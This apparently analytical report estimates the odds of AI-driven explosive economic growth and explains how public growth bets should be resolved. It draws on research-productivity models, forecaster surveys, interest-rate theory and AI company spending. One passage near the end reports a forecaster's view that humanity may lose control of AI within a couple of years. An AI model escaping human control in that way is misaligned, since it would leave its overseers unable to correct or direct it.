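growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

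For technology to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. This gives a simple rule:

steady growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. If it is one third, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to raise technology by 1 percent a year.

When people do the research, R can't grow much faster than the population for long. Now suppose AI does it, and society spends a constant share of output on AI researchers. With a constant population, output rises roughly in proportion to technology, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

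growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if the returns to research are above 1, meaning that λ is greater than β, and slows down if they are below 1. The table shows an example of each, with λ equal to 1 and growth starting at 2 percent a year.

| Level of technology | Growth if β is 3.1 (returns of 0.32) | Growth if β is 0.5 (returns of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
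| 4 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 16 | almost 0 | 8% |
| 64 | almost 0 | 16% |

In the first case, doubling technology doubles the number of AI researchers but makes progress 8.6 times as hard, so growth falls by about three quarters. In the second case, the same doubling makes progress only 1.4 times as hard, so growth rises by 41 percent.

Even in the accelerating case, growth takes almost 90 years to rise from 2 to 16 percent. The condition shows which way growth will eventually go, but is little help in predicting whether it will get there by 2033. Growth can rise that quickly only if research effort jumps when AI takes over.

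The condition also assumes that people still do most of the work outside research. If machines can do that work too, growth can accelerate with lower returns to research. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Erdil and Besiroglu found that returns of 0.32 would be enough if a 1 percent increase in machines, including AI workers, raised output by at least 0.68 percent. Today a 1 percent increase raises output by about 0.4 percent.

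### What happens when researchers can be copied

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the returns of 0.32. It compared research effort with progress across many industries and found that effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years or so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth in income per person steady.

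The Foundation for American Innovation treats this as strong evidence against explosive growth. With returns of 0.32, automating research alone would indeed have a modest long-run effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise steady growth from about a third of the population growth rate to about half.

But the effect could be much larger for a few years. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers worldwide. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. If AI could do all research and the number of AI researchers kept growing at this pace, technology would eventually grow by about 30 percent a year with returns of 0.32.

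Such a boom couldn't last, because spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy forever. But the 2026 bet requires only one four-quarter period of exceptional growth, so MacAskill could win even if ideas became harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate.

The calculation depends on why research effort has risen for decades without making growth faster. Ideas may have become much harder to find, or extra researchers may add very little. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, points out that the estimate of 0.32 assumes that extra researchers help substantially, which the data don't show. If λ is close to zero, millions of AI researchers would barely speed up progress.

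Research by AI might also be more productive than past experience suggests. The average ability of human researchers may have declined as research expanded, but a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that allowing for this raises the returns to research from about 0.33 to 0.6. That is still below 1, but it would make a temporary boom stronger.

### Davidson's argument and the GATE model

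Davidson thinks AI could restore the link between output and research that broke when richer people began having fewer children. His argument depends on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A country that doubles its workers, factories and stock of ideas therefore more than doubles its output. Once AI systems can replace workers and researchers, higher output can pay for more of all three.

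Davidson also cites evidence that larger populations come up with more ideas. Among five regions isolated from each other, the ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched the ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions are a small sample, and ancient population estimates are unreliable, but the result is what his theory predicts.

The same theory gives a reason to expect slower growth if AI doesn't replace researchers. As population growth slows, the number of people looking for ideas will grow more slowly too. Davidson therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century.

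Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), quantifies a version of this feedback. Its first part converts spending on chips and AI research into computing power, accounting for improvements in hardware and software. The second estimates what share of tasks AI can do with that power. The third calculates output, some of which pays for more AI. The model leaves out research unrelated to AI, so it doesn't test whether AI would invent better medicines or materials.

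With its standard settings, GATE predicted world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Epoch AI therefore added three frictions:

- AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks.

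With all three frictions, world output grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. Without them, growth already exceeds 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent. The frictions slow growth, but it still becomes explosive around the point when AI can do everything.

GATE's investment figures are a reason to distrust its timing. Its recommended AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The first two frictions reduce initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far above actual spending. One reason may be that in GATE a single planner invests for everyone's benefit, while real companies need profits and financing. The 12 percent result is a better guide to what partial automation could do than to when it will happen.

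### Faster software on the same chips

AI could speed up AI research before it speeds up research in general. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. This is often called a software intelligence explosion. The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, so progress accelerates if the returns to research are above 1.

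Returns to research seem much higher for software than for the whole economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies returns above 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a value of exactly 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. These estimates are so close to 1 that a small error could change the conclusion.

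If the returns are above 1, software progress could accelerate quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that software quality would have to double about 8.5 times for its growth rate to rise tenfold. If progress started at the current pace of tripling every year, those doublings would take roughly two years.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects software to the rest of the economy. Better AI also helps researchers in other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The result shows that a little automation elsewhere can matter a lot once AI research runs without people, though nobody expects growth to be literally infinite.

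### What could hold research back

Experiments take time, no matter how clever the researcher is. Suppose a new medicine takes three years to design and seven years to test. If AI cuts the design time to zero, the whole process is only 1.4 times as fast. Trammell and Korinek consider whether such delays could put a ceiling on technological growth, so that extra researchers could bring growth closer to the ceiling but never above it.

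They also give a reason why AI might raise the ceiling. Human researchers share what they know slowly, while a large AI system could work on a problem as a single unit and need fewer rounds of trial and error. This advantage would be smaller if the missing information has to come from factories, hospitals or customers. AI systems might then have to wait for the economy to grow before they could learn more from it.

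Computing power could be another limit, because AIs doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly train its released models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that the outcome depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If it can't, a software explosion on a fixed number of chips requires ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have caused one by themselves. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure from company data how well thinking can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

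People may also still have to do some research steps, which would then be weak links like those in production. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between making AI cheaper to run and making it able to do more. Cheaper AI speeds up the steps it already does, but the human steps soon limit the pace of research. Research can keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI also lets it take over enough of the remaining human steps. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

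Faster research could discourage companies from paying for it. An inventor often makes money only until someone invents something better. If AI shortened that period from ten years to one, many inventions would no longer be worth developing. Governments could fund more of the work, and AI could make research cheaper, but neither would guarantee enough investment.

Even if research raised productivity, output might not rise as much, because people tend to work less as they grow richer. If output per hour rose by 15 percent and people worked 5 percent fewer hours, output would rise by only about 9 percent, and MacAskill would not yet win. But human hours matter less as machines do more of the work. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers receive about 45 percent of income, so a 5 percent cut in their hours would reduce output by only a little over 2 percent. People might also want fewer machines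 once they had most of what they needed, which would be a more serious problem for a boom that depended on building them.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI is to improving itself at an accelerating rate. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculated that progress would accelerate without more chips or people if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

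One estimate puts the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still close to zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

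The 9 percent figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' work is only part of research. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point.

But the average may hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI wasn't yet contributing enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that its contribution was growing and could soon be large enough.

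This doesn't contradict the six-year simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which assumes that AI already does all software research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI helps people who still do part of the work.

### Why growth could come after the deadline

AI research could speed up years before GDP does. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. It could solve famous mathematical problems and rapidly improve its own software while making much slower progress in messier work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

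Even when AI produces useful inventions, companies have to test them, build factories and persuade customers to buy. Local opposition can also slow data centre construction. In the first three months of 2026, it led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States.

Suppose AI takes over all AI research at the start of 2029, and two years later software is improving ten times as fast. If better AI then takes three years to raise output growth to 15 percent, growth reaches that level in early 2034. MacAskill would lose, even though he was right about the intelligence explosion and it began five years before the deadline. Barnett's bets would still have almost nine years left.

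The delay could be shorter. Firms can start using new software within days, and building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them. In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth would pass 15 percent before the six years were up. But if reaching that rate took most of the six years, AI would have to automate all software research by about 2028 for MacAskill to win.

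## What surveys, models and markets expect

The fast-growth side breaks even at a 20 percent chance of winning in both the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* and Barnett's bets on world output. Based on history alone, its chance of winning the US bet is about 5 to 10 percent, so evidence about AI has to raise that to at least 20 percent to justify taking that side. Many economists, AI researchers and investors have views on AI and growth, but few have forecast the events these bets cover.

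### What economists and AI experts predict

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities ran it from October 2025 to February 2026. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy, and superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it, so those who did may not be typical.

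Participants forecast US growth overall and under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

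The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, averaged over five years. Each figure in brackets is the chance that the average exceeds 10 percent.

| Period and scenario | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% (0.0%) | 2.5% (0.0%) | 2.5% (0.0%) | 2.4% (0.1%) |
| 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 3.3% (1.5%) | 3.7% (3.5%) | 3.7% (3.4%) | 3.5% (2.0%) |
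| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% (0.9%) | 3.0% (1.4%) | 2.5% (0.4%) | 2.8% (0.8%) |
| 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | 3.5% (5.0%) | 5.3% (10.4%) | 4.0% (5.6%) | 4.5% (7.4%) |

The 5.3 percent growth forecast that Smith compared with the 2026 bet is for the late 2040s and assumes rapid AI progress. For the late 2020s overall, the AI experts expected 2.5 percent growth, as did the economists.

The median economist expected growth of only 3.3 percent under rapid progress, with robots that surpass people at most physical work. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent even though AI can't do any physical work. In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars to hold growth back.

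Other polls sound more optimistic, but their questions are vaguer. In the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, from late 2025, about 46 percent of a panel of US economists agreed that AI would substantially raise growth in income per head over the next ten years. Olivier Blanchard, a member of one of the center's panels, said AI would probably add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. That would be a substantial improvement on 2 percent, but far short of a boom.

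### Five-year averages and one-year tests

The low chances of average growth above 10 percent count less against MacAskill than they seem to, because his test is much easier to meet. To average 10 percent a year for five years, GDP has to grow by a total of 61 percent. MacAskill needs only one year in which total GDP grows by about 15.6 percent. If GDP grows 2.5 percent in each of the other four years, the five-year average is only 5 percent.

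The survey also measured small chances poorly. Participants did not have to state a probability of growth above 10 percent. They gave a middle forecast, a low one that growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high one that it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Karger and colleagues then fitted a bell curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Someone who saw an 8 percent chance of growth above 10 percent, and otherwise expected ordinary growth, could have given a high forecast within the ordinary range. The bell curve would then have put the chance of growth above 10 percent near zero.

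The high forecasts themselves are more useful. About three quarters of the economists gave 5 percent or less, so they saw at most a 10 percent chance that growth would average more than 5 percent in 2025–2029. That chance includes outcomes such as steady 6 percent growth, in which MacAskill would lose, so few of these economists can have thought a year of 15 percent growth before 2030 was close to 20 percent likely.

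But the bet runs until the end of 2033, and the survey skips from 2029 to 2045. An AI boom would be more likely in the early 2030s than in the late 2020s, so an economist could give MacAskill a better chance than these answers suggest. A 20 percent chance would still be difficult to reach. The rapid scenario has a probability of only 14 percent, so even if it guaranteed a year of 15 percent growth, the economist would also have to see a good chance of equally capable AI arriving shortly after 2030.

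The last answers came in February 2026, so they don't reflect later AI progress. A separate panel that answered that month considered the rapid scenario more likely than the survey's participants did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. Faster AI progress may therefore have had little effect on economists' growth forecasts.

### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham, by contrast, concluded from his list of 14 published estimates that forecasters disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy.

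The list seems to support him. In twelve of the estimates, AI adds at most 2.8 percentage points to annual growth, while the other two are 18 and 30 percent. The low estimates mostly assume limited AI. Acemoglu, for example, assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use for 23 percent of those, or about 5 percent of all tasks. The 2.8-point estimate, by Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, assumes that AI makes mental work, which is about 60 percent of the economy, 30 percent more productive. That raises output by 18 percent over ten years, and faster innovation adds another point a year. The 18 percent growth estimate comes from a model in which machines can do everything within 20 years.

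The 12 low estimates are weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be, because some are partly based on others. The IMF's estimate for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's for the United States both use Acemoglu's 23 percent. The Bank for International Settlements based its productivity assumption on the Baily estimate and one from Goldman Sachs. The highest figure isn't quite a forecast, since Erdil, who led the work on Epoch AI's model, said he didn't personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

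Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by splitting up the variation in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84 percent of it came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely each scenario was. These economists' disagreement about the economy therefore accounted for about 50 times as much of the variation as their disagreement about AI.

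Expecting faster AI progress raises a person's growth forecast substantially only if they think such progress would cause a boom. The median economist expected growth of 2.6 percent with moderate AI progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from the moderate to the rapid scenario raises that economist's overall forecast by only 0.07 points. The same change adds about 1.7 points for someone who shares the moderate forecast but expects 20 percent growth from rapid progress.

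The survey probably included few people who expect explosive growth, so it can't show what separates them from everyone else. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people could accept the rapid scenario and still imagine different machines, and their method would count some of that difference as disagreement about the economy.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that people disagree about whether AI will master work that is hard to check, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, and whether it can automate invention. They also disagree about how far regulation, liability and old habits will delay its use. Wage trends could help settle the disagreement about AI's abilities. If copywriters' wages fall while nurses' hold up, AI is probably automating only the easier tasks. In May 2026, pay gaps between occupations had not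 narrowed, which favoured the sceptics.

Moll and MacAskill's disagreement looks more like the one among the surveyed economists. Moll is extremely bullish about AI but still bets against a boom, so better AI alone might not change his mind.

### Forecasts of a single exceptional year

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with a test much closer to the bets. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. After reading each other's arguments, the superforecasters lowered their median to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent.

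Any year of world output growth high enough for Barnett to beat Caplan would also pass this test. A superforecaster who gave 2.5 percent therefore can't consistently give Barnett a higher chance than that. An AI expert who gave 25 percent could take Barnett's side only by putting at least four fifths of that chance on growth of 30 percent before 2043. Even most of the AI experts of 2022 would therefore be wise to refuse his side of the bet, unless they have since become much more confident. The more recent Metaculus forecast gave Barnett a 15 percent chance, which is also below his break-even point.

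The institute then asked 22 people with opposing views on AI to spend 20 to 80 hours each studying the other side's arguments, and their forecasts still didn't converge. The Asterisk article, which is sceptical of explosive growth, argues that the arguments on both sides are too weak to change anyone's mind, partly because growth models can produce either a boom or business as usual.

Forecasts about AI itself can also help, but each must be combined with the probability that such AI would cause explosive growth. In their 2023 debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. In November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put Erdil's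 estimate at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo's at more than 50 percent.

The table shows what else each of them would have to assume to give the fast-growth side of the 2026 bet a 20 percent chance.

| Forecaster | Stated chance | What else has to be likely | How likely it has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu | 65% | AI automates most tasks early enough for a boom by 2033 | 31% |
| Clancy | 10–20% | the same | 100%, even at his highest figure |
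| Erdil | about 20% | the explosion leads to a 15 percent year by 2033 | 100% |
| Kokotajlo | over 50% | the same | less than 40% |

These calculations leave out other routes to fast growth, so they are slightly too strict. Besiroglu and Clancy were also estimating the chance of a whole decade of explosive growth, which is less likely than a single 15 percent year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he may still see some chance of it arriving much earlier without an intelligence explosion.

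Kokotajlo, of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the only one whose 2026 forecast clearly favours MacAskill's side. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If the better AI that followed had a 60 percent chance of causing a year of 15 percent growth by 2033, his forecast would imply at least a 30 percent chance that MacAskill's side wins. But he also expects humanity to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, so he might doubt that the winner could collect.

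So 20 percent looks too high to most economists and superforecasters. It looks low mainly to people who expect AI research to run without humans within a few years and factories, hospitals and offices to change soon afterwards.

### What interest rates could reveal

Investors risk far more money on the future than these bettors do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would rise sharply if investors expected explosive growth.

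People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and may prefer to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates go up. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either, so fear of extinction has the same effect. In the simplest version of the theory:

real interest rate = ρ + m + γ × g

Here ρ measures impatience, m is the yearly risk of death and g is the growth of consumption. The parameter γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by one point.

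Chow and colleagues compared growth with the interest on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But these data come from periods when growth varied by a few percentage points, so they can't show how investors would respond to the prospect of 15 or 30 percent growth.

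Share prices are harder to interpret. Explosive growth would raise profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today, and fear of extinction would lower prices. A boom in AI shares therefore doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth.

The argument is strongest if investors are nearly certain of a boom. The next table shows how much the real interest rate on a ten-year bond would rise if γ were 1, everyone's consumption grew at the same rate, and growth without a boom were 2 percent a year.

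| What happens within ten years | Rise in the rate if investors are certain | Rise if they see a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One year of 15% growth | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Five years of 15% growth | 6.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Human extinction | no limit | 2.2 points |

Investors could therefore give MacAskill's side exactly its break-even probability while long-term rates rose by less than a point. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a rise that small. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also push rates up even if the boom never came. If rates didn't rise at all, that would be evidence that investors don't widely expect a decade of explosive growth, but it would be of little help in judging whether 20 percent is the right figure for a single year.

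The gains from AI might also be uneven. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total income barely changes, so most people would have no reason to save less. People who feared for their jobs might save more, which would hold interest rates down.

Uncertainty about growth can also hold down interest rates. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, describe an economy with expected long-term growth of about 7 percent a year. With γ at 1, the simple formula would put interest rates about 5 percentage points higher than at 2 percent growth. In their model, the rate on safe assets rises by only about half a point, because growth is so uncertain that people want safe savings. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about 3 points.

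### What AI companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter derived their growth figures from what AI companies must expect if their spending makes sense. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026, mostly from the companies themselves, total about $755 billion.

In the model, the capital a company wants rises in proportion to how productive that capital will be. The spending expected up to 2027 is worthwhile only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level. Because the sector is still a small part of the economy, that increase alone would add only about 5 percentage points to total US growth by 2030, or a little over one point a year.

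Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50 percent chance. If both happen, AI-sector productivity is about 20 times as high as before the boom. At the top of their range, AI adds 58 percentage points to total growth by 2030 and makes up 39 percent of the economy. Together with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, that would raise GDP by about two thirds in four years. Most of the increase would come after 2027, so growth would almost certainly exceed 15 percent in at least one year and MacAskill would win.

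But the paper's introduction gives only about 40 points for its highest scenario. At that figure, growth would average roughly 13 percent a year from 2028 to 2030, and the bet would depend on whether growth was much higher in one year than in the others.

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of each jump, which they chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and to match the wide range of industry forecasts. If the two jumps are independent, the chance of both is 25 percent, slightly above MacAskill's break-even point. This support for MacAskill's side of the bet depends on the assumed 50 percent. With a 40 percent chance of each jump, the chance of both would be 16 percent, and his side would lose money on average.

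The companies may also be wrong about what their spending will achieve. Each may be spending more than it would like because it fears falling behind the others. The five companies' worldwide spending in 2026 is equivalent to about 2.4 percent of US GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. Telecoms companies had expected demand to justify their networks, and several of the largest went bankrupt when demand didn't grow fast enough.

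## How a growth bet should be resolved

The table compares the terms of the main bets, treating Barnett's two as one. The break-even probability in the last row is for the side that expects more change.

| | MacAskill's side against Moll's | Barnett against Caplan and Sanders | Karnofsky against Caplan | Brynjolfsson against Gordon | DeBoer's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Real GDP per capita | Real GWP (or energy use, against Sanders) | Real GWP, including output that official figures miss | Output per hour in nonfarm business | 17 economic indicators |
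| Region | United States | World | World | United States | United States |
| Threshold | 15% growth | 30% growth | Four times the baseline, or half of it | Average growth above 1.8% a year | Any of 17 limits |
| Deadline | End of 2033 | Start of 2043 | End of 2044 | End of 2029 | February 2029 |
| Baseline | Highest quarter up to a year earlier | Highest earlier year | 2024 | First quarter of 2020 | Mostly February 2026 |
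| Judge | BEA figures, with an arbiter for disputes | Not specified in the published terms | Caplan | Official figures | Mostly official figures |
| Payment | Cash, adjusted for inflation | Value of shares bought in 2023 | Cash, adjusted for inflation | $400 | $5,000 |
| Break-even | 20% | 20% | 17% | 50% if the stakes are equal | 50% if the stakes are equal |

Each bet is all-or-nothing, so Moll would collect the same amount whether growth peaked at 2 percent or at 14 percent. None requires AI to have caused the growth. The bets differ most in how long fast growth has to last. MacAskill and Barnett need one exceptional year, Brynjolfsson needs a good average over ten years, and Karnofsky needs the economy to reach a certain size within the 20 years.

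### Five steps to a win

For MacAskill to win the bet because of AI, four things have to happen by the end of 2033: AI becomes capable enough, firms use it widely, that use raises output per head by 15 percent in a year, and official figures show the rise. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for someone fairly optimistic about each step.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far | Chance that this step was the first to fail, if MacAskill loses |
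|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough | 80% | 80% | 24% |
| Firms use it widely | 70% | 56% | 28% |
| Output per head rises 15% in a year | 60% | 34% | 26% |
| Official figures show the rise | 90% | 30% | 4% |
| It happens by the end of 2033 | 50% | 15% | 18% |

This person thinks each step has at least a 50 percent chance of happening, but gives MacAskill only a 15 percent chance of winning. At odds of 4 to 1, they should bet on Moll's side.

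If MacAskill loses, people won't be able to tell from the result which step failed. The loss makes every explanation more likely in the same proportion, so people who expected different steps to fail can keep their explanations. The person in the example would lower their estimate that AI had become capable enough only from 80 to 76 percent. By 2034 they would know much more about AI's abilities, but from other evidence. They would learn far more from a win, because all five steps must have happened unless something other than AI caused the growth.

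Without the deadline, the same person would give MacAskill a 30 percent chance of winning and should take his side. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast substantially higher chances of transformative AGI after 2043, so Sanders could win his bet against Barnett and still expect the technology to arrive later.

### False yes and false no results

A bet gives a false yes if the fast-growth side wins without an AI boom, and a false no if the boom happens but that side loses.

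| Wrong result | Cause | Clause that guards against it | Cost of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| False yes | War | Cancel the bet if defence spending passes a set share of GDP | Also cancels an AI boom during an arms race |
| False yes | New accounting methods | Take both growth figures from the same release | The baseline can change after the bet begins |
| False yes | Rebound from a recession | Measure from the prior peak | Leaves out some real growth after a crisis |
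| False no | Growth rises too late | Add a later deadline | A longer wait and more risk of default |
| False no | GDP misses some output | Let a judge count it, or add a measure such as energy use | More room for disputes |
| False no | The agency drops the data series | Name a replacement in advance | The replacement may give a slightly different growth rate |

The risk that a bet resolves yes when the claim it tests is false matters most to someone who is nearly certain of winning. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one condition for a crash is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. The bettor who doubts a crash gives himself a 4 percent chance of losing, mostly because one of the companies named in the bet might collapse from fraud or internal turmoil, so if he loses, he will probably still think he was right about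 the AI market.

A confident sceptic about growth has the same problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2 percent chance that AI will cause 15 percent growth and a 2 percent chance that something else will. If growth reaches 15 percent, that alone gives them no reason to think AI was more likely than not the cause. Someone who started with 20 percent for AI and 2 percent for everything else would be 91 percent sure that AI was responsible.

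A war large enough to raise growth this much would be obvious. Accounting changes are harder to notice, but they are usually small. In its September 2026 update, the BEA (2026) replaced a software price index with a composite of three indexes. If the affected products made up 3 percent of GDP and the new index fell 10 percentage points a year faster than the old one, measured growth would rise by about 0.3 percentage points.

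The BEA is also working out how to count as investment the databases that firms build for their own use. *Toward Economics Statistics On* estimates that counting them would have raised US growth by 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024. The effect could be larger if AI made such data much more valuable, but it would have to be nearly 200 times as large to provide the 13 extra points that MacAskill needs.

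Bettors could make a much bigger error by comparing figures from different releases. The BEA's 2023 update raised its estimate of US GDP by 1.7 percent, according to Apricitas' *America's Economy Was Bigger Than We Thought*. Anyone who compared a new figure with an old peak would have mistaken that revision for growth. A new base year could cause a larger error. If prices had risen 20 percent between the old and new base years, the same mistake would show 20 percent growth in an economy that hadn't grown.

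The 2026 bet is less likely to lose its data series than a bet on an obscure statistic. In September 2025, the BEA (2025) stopped updating some older tables and discontinued some detailed ones, but planned no changes to the tables in its main GDP release. To avoid a later dispute, the bettors could agree now to divide the BEA's real GDP figure by the US population if the agency ever stops publishing GDP per capita.

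### Testing the half-point margin

If a release puts growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the 2026 bettors will use the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. From 1999 to 2022, the agency's estimates of quarterly real growth changed by an average of 0.58 percentage points between the first and third estimates, according to three of its economists in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024).

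Those are annual rates, so the level of output changed by only about a quarter as much. If an economy had grown by 15 percent over four quarters, an average revision would change that figure by about 0.17 points. The half-point margin is three times as large, so in normal times it is wide enough to include most first estimates that revisions would move to the other side of 15 percent.

Some revisions are larger. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. A revision of that size would move a four-quarter growth rate of 15 percent by about a quarter of a point, or half the margin.

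But the third estimate is hardly more accurate than the first. Fixler and colleagues compared both with the latest available figures, which draw on tax records and more complete surveys. The first estimates of quarterly growth were off by an average of 1.21 percentage points and the third by 1.19. The average error fell to 0.78 points with the second annual update, but that comes roughly two years after the quarter.

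Errors in different quarters partly cancel out over a year. Annual growth calculated from third estimates differed from the latest figures by an average of 0.37 percentage points, which is the closest guide to how much the bet's four-quarter measure might be revised. If revisions follow a bell curve, a third estimate of 15.1 percent has about a 40 percent chance of eventually being revised below 15 percent, and an estimate of 15.5 percent has about a one in seven chance.

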